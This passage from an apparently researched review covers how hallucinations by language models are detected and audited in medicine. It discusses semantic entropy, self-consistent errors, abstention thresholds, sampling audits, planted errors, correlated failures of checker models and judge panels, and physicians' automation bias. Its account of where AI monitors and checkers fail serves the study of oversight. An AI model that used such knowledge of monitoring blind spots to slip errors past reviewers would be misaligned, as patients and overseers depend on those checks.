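Without the grouping, differences in wording would count as uncertainty. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", which belong in the same group. Two answers are grouped only if each implies the other, so "heart attack" and "heart disease" stay separate, because a heart attack implies heart disease but not the reverse.

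Suppose a doctor describes a patient with sudden chest pain and asks a model for the diagnosis ten times:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different diagnoses | 3.32 |
| Six heart attack, three lung clot, one torn aorta | 1.30 |
| Ten heart attack, and the patient is having one | 0 |
| Ten heart attack, but the patient has a torn aorta | 0 |

The last two rows have the same score, so semantic entropy cannot distinguish them. Registration variance likewise misses a constant error, because such an error has no spread.

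Farquhar and colleagues presented the method in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), they showed that it can detect some hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model) and that it works on previously unseen questions. The method requires generating several answers to each question and grouping them. Kossen and colleagues therefore developed semantic entropy probes, which aim to provide a similar signal with less computation.

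*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) adapts the method to lists of possible diagnoses. It divides the entropy by the maximum possible for that number of groups, so the score runs from 0 to 1. An even split between two diagnoses scores 1, as does an even split among ten, so a doctor would need to see the groups as well as the score.

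### Errors that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) ran Llama 3 8B, a small open model, ten times on each question in a reading test. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. An alarm based on semantic entropy could catch these only by flagging every answer, so its sensitivity on this test could not usefully exceed about 88%.

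Drawing more samples helps detect an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it in 35% of cases, and thirty samples in 4%. If it gives the wrong answer every time, no number of samples will reveal the error. The fine-tuning paper proposes retraining the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, which requires access to the model.

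Another option is to rephrase the question, which is similar to warping the input of a trained registration network. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from errors that recur under any phrasing. Rephrasing can expose only the first kind. The paper calls the recurring errors "confabulations", but the literature on semantic entropy uses that word for the errors that semantic entropy can detect.

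### How well detectors find wrong answers

Studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which averaged results over several models, semantic entropy was the best single method on general trivia, but every method did much worse on a set of medical questions. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (November 2026) reported AUCs of 0.72 to 0.84 for Gemma 7B, a small Google model, on five sets of questions. The highest AUC was on biomedical questions, so medical subject matter does not always make the methods perform worse.

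*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared ways of detecting wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Models pick up these misconceptions from people and repeat them with little variation. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, was barely better than chance. Probes did better. These are small classifiers trained on labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity.

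The last column of the table converts each AUC into false alarms, again assuming two normal curves of equal width.

| Questions | Detector | AUC | Correct answers flagged if the alarm catches 80% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 28% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 31% |
| Medical (MedicalQA) | Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 54% |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 71% |
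| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Probes | 0.77–0.92 | 13–42% |

A clinic would soon stop using an alarm that interrupts doctors on half of the correct answers. Probes look more promising, but they need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. They can also be less accurate on harder material. On the medical questions, the semantic entropy probes had an AUC of only 0.61.

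Several of these figures come from small open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 make fewer errors. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then corrected it to 2%. A lower error rate doesn't make the remaining errors easier to detect. If training mainly removes the mistakes a model was unsure about, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be self-consistent.

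### Abstaining on medical questions

A system that can estimate its own reliability could pass a question to a clinician instead of answering it. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this on a medical question-answering system made of language-model agents. The system draws eight answers to a multiple-choice question and stops if they all agree. Otherwise, it searches the medical literature, adds what it finds and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

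With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 (59%) of the test questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset. The unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero on all of these questions because the answers form only one group.

Wang and colleagues therefore used two other measures of uncertainty. The first compares the reasons given for the eight answers. For each of the 28 pairs, a model estimates the probability that each conclusion implies the other, and the measure averages the lower of the two probabilities across all pairs. A low average suggests that the answers agree but the reasons don't. For the second measure, the system searches for evidence against its own answer, shows it to the model and counts how many of the eight answers stay the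 same.

When challenged, wrong answers changed more often than right ones (14.0–26.5% compared with 3.3–5.5%), but most wrong answers still did not change. A combined score that also used how agreement formed over the rounds separated right from wrong consensus with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.51 for agreement at the end of the process.

The system then chose a threshold that would keep its error rate on the questions it answered below 15%, with a statistical guarantee. On average it answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. If those averages applied to all 746 questions, the system would give about 413 answers, 37 of them wrong, and withhold 333, 63 of them wrong. Abstention would therefore stop almost two-thirds of the errors, but it would also withhold 270 correct answers, or 42% of the total correct.

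The guaranteed limit of 15% is loose, since the unanimous answers were wrong only 13.4% of the time before the system withheld any. The system probably withheld so many because it had too few test questions to prove that the rate was below 15%. With more questions from the same source, it could answer about nine in ten. The guarantee also holds only if later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, which a hospital cannot assume.

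### Sampling audits and the 3/n rule

In a sampling audit, people check a random sample of a system's outputs against an independent reference. The audit doesn't depend on any signal from the model, so it finds self-consistent errors as easily as other errors. Of the unanimous MedQA answers, 13.4% were wrong, so a reviewer who checked 21 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. An audit that sampled only high-entropy answers would include none of the unanimous ones.

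The harder case is an audit that finds nothing. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean audit one time in twenty satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean checks bound the error rate at 1% with 95% confidence. This is the earlier calculation of how many outputs to check, read the other way round.

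Wang and colleagues' guarantee rests on the same reasoning. Their test computes the probability of seeing E errors or fewer among n answers if the true rate were at the limit. With E at zero, that probability is (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding errors raises the bound:

| Errors found | Upper bound on the rate | Bound after 300 checks | Checks needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 300 |
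| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6% | 775 |

Auditing for rare errors takes a lot of time. The search of radiotherapy records described earlier found vertebra errors in 0.04% of sessions. Showing that an error rate is no higher than that takes 7,500 checks with no errors. At three minutes each, the checks would take a physicist 375 hours. On a machine that treats 30 patients a day, this would mean checking every session for 250 working days.

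A single hospital has too few cases to confirm a very low rate of missed errors quickly, as Kehayias and colleagues' deployed check for wrong-vertebra spine treatments shows. Over 15 months, staff followed up only the 49 flagged cases out of 520, so they measured the tool's false alarms but not its misses. If they had also checked the other 471 and found no errors, the upper bound on the rate of missed errors would have been 0.6%. The estimated rate was 0.03%. To confirm it, the hospital would have to audit 10,000 cases without finding a missed error, which would take about 24 years. Hospitals could pool their audits, but the pooled average might hide a higher rate at one site with unusual patients.

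Audits are more practical where errors are more common. For example, OpenAI gave hallucination rates of 2% and 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If an auditor checked 100 answers and found two hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.2% to 7.0%, which includes both rates. Twenty hallucinations in 1,000 answers would give an interval of 1.2% to 3.1%, which excludes 4.2%.

The rule also requires a random sample and an unchanged system. If a developer replaces the model after 200 clean checks, those checks are evidence about the old model. An average over all outputs can also hide poor performance in a subgroup. Three hundred clean checks might include only ten patients with an extra vertebra, so the audit would provide almost no evidence about how well the system works for those patients.

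### Planted errors

Reviewers can miss errors. If they recognise a share s of the errors they examine, then n checks that find no errors put an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/(n × s), instead of 3/n. For example, if s is 70%, 300 such checks give an upper bound of about 1.4%.

To measure s, someone can plant wrong outputs among ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers catch, as Court and colleagues did with prescriptions and margins. This also avoids the shortage of real errors, because preparing 20 planted errors takes an afternoon, while collecting 20 real ones at a rate of 0.04% would take 50,000 sessions.

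This estimate is also imprecise when few errors are planted. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, s could be from 46% to 88%. At 46%, the bound after 300 clean checks would be 2.2%. A reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors might still miss one error in ten.

The larger weakness is that people choose which errors to plant. The vertebra detector's thresholds, for example, caught a smaller share of real errors than of simulated ones. With a language model, an auditor might plant a wrong dose in a summary but never think to plant an omission. Reusing real errors from past audits is safer where there are enough of them. There also needs to be a reliable way to remove planted outputs before anyone acts on them, so practice cases are a better place for them when a patient is waiting.

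Planted mistakes can also test automatic checkers, which takes much less effort because no person has to stay attentive. But the test is informative only if the planted mistakes resemble the ones the main model makes. A second language model may easily catch an error a person invented but accept one the first model produced.

### When language models are wrong together

Using one language model to check another is cheap, and many developers do it. How much it helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and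 13%.

A checker can answer each question itself and raise a flag when its answer differs from the model's. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the model gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it misses 30% of the model's errors. Wrong answers may match more often in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

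Vendors and researchers often summarise overlap as an average correlation between pairs of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this figure does not determine how often all the models fail at once, which sets the limit on any vote or any rule for choosing among their answers. A small example shows why. Two groups of three models answer the same four questions:

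| Question | Models wrong in group A | Models wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both groups, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on one. This is exactly the overlap expected from independent errors, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. But on every question at least one model in group A is right, while all the models in group B are wrong on the first question.

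Chen tested 67 models available in mid-2026, from the strongest commercial ones to small open ones. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 shared failures, the exact 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Strong models solve almost all the problems in this set, so some of the 17 may reflect errors in the answer key or automatic grading instead of a shared mistake. The same pattern appeared in programming, where Chen graded the code by running it and all the models failed on the same 7.9% of tasks. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, the shared failure rate was 12.7%. This result matters for agents because they rarely have a list of options to choose from.

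Panels of judges have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. More judges would hardly help, because the formula levels off at 1/φ, or 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

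All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all have given the same wrong verdict. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. This makes the result a weaker measure of accuracy, but a panel that is unanimous where people disagree is also misleading.

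Switching to a different kind of model may not fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models designed for grading. The language models repeated nearly all of one grading model's confident errors, even with more effort per case, so passing uncertain cases from one kind to the other brought little gain. The results do not show whether the cause is shared training data, overly literal reading of instructions or disagreement among the human raters.

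These results are a good reason to give the checker something the first model did not have, such as a pharmacy record or a test it can run. Hospitals can also measure directly how much the errors of the two overlap, by taking cases that the first model got wrong and counting how many the checker accepts.

### Judging work with no measurable answer

In the studies above, someone knew the right answer or could collect 100 opinions. Research proposals have no such reference, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the judgement of experienced AI safety researchers instead.

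A language model wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set separately on a scale from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was about 53% before the discussion, and 68% among the revised scores in which they had strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

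The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and includes only confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including some that ranked first on tests of agents.

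With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so 60% is weak evidence that even the best model was better than chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. They also think future models could close the gap.

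Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people to get the 77% figure for human agreement, because only 50 of the 92 pairs had a second researcher who had scored both proposals. A direct comparison on those 50 pairs gave 83%. Neither figure measures whether the researchers were right. The test also leaves out close calls, so both people and models would probably agree less on the choices that a funder finds difficult.

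A judge's verdicts can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, caught 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound and accepted every sound one. A harsher prompt moved the model's threshold, so it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Without experts' labels, a user could not tell which prompt was better, or that the model was approving almost everything with the first one.

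Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on more ordinary work, using real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index. A company that used such agents would still need people to review their output, so it is important to know how well people do this.

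### Physicians given wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group had access to error-free suggestions, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions.

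About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the suggestions, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Wang and colleagues report a difference of 14 percentage points. If the advice affected only the physicians who looked at it, their scores were about 20 points lower on average.

The trial compared physicians given wrong advice with physicians given error-free advice, and no group worked unaided. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the benefit of correct advice, so the harm relative to unaided work could be smaller. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It does show that wrong advice was less safe than error-free advice even when physicians were trained and free to ignore it, so a requirement to follow the tool can't explain the result.

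This extends the finding from contour editing, where physicians left most of an outline's error in place. In that task, the contour was already on the screen and changing it took effort. Wrong advice also affected diagnoses, even though physicians write those themselves.

A successor trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. It randomized 72 AI-trained physicians, who assessed six cases alongside a language model's recommendations. According to the trial registration, reproduced by Syfrah, the model was ChatGPT-5.1 and both groups saw its recommendations. One group also saw two prompts: the model's baseline accuracy, and a colour for each case showing how much confidence to place in the recommendation.

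The baseline figure can make a physician more sceptical in general, but it applies equally to right and wrong recommendations. Of the two prompts, only the colour can direct attention to the cases that need it, and its accuracy is limited by the detector's.

Suppose a detector with an AUC of 0.70, like semantic entropy on the harder medical questions, coloured 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the wrong ones:

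| Colour | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 43 | 27% |
| Green | 4 | 37 | 10% |

The colours are informative, since a green recommendation is half as likely to be wrong as an average one. But a physician who stopped checking green recommendations would accept all four errors among them, including self-consistent ones. Most red recommendations would be right, so physicians could learn to ignore red as well. A trial that assigned the colours by hand and marked every planted error red would overstate how well the same display could work with a real detector.

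Abstention acts earlier, by keeping some wrong advice from the physician. Based on the figures in *Unanimously Wrong*, it would cut the number of wrong unanimous answers that reach a physician from 100 to about 37. The physician would then need the skill and time to work without help on the questions where advice was withheld.

Even a physician whose judgment is not influenced by the model might miss its mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that models learn largely from text written by people and may absorb the same shortcuts that mislead clinicians. Other causes of error differ, since fatigue affects physicians, while reordering the same clinical facts can change a model's answer. The paper argues that each hospital should measure how much its physicians' errors overlap with the model's on the same cases. Suppose physicians working alone misdiagnose 20% of all patients,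 but 50% of the patients whom the model also gets wrong. Their review could then remove at most half of the model's errors, even with no automation bias.
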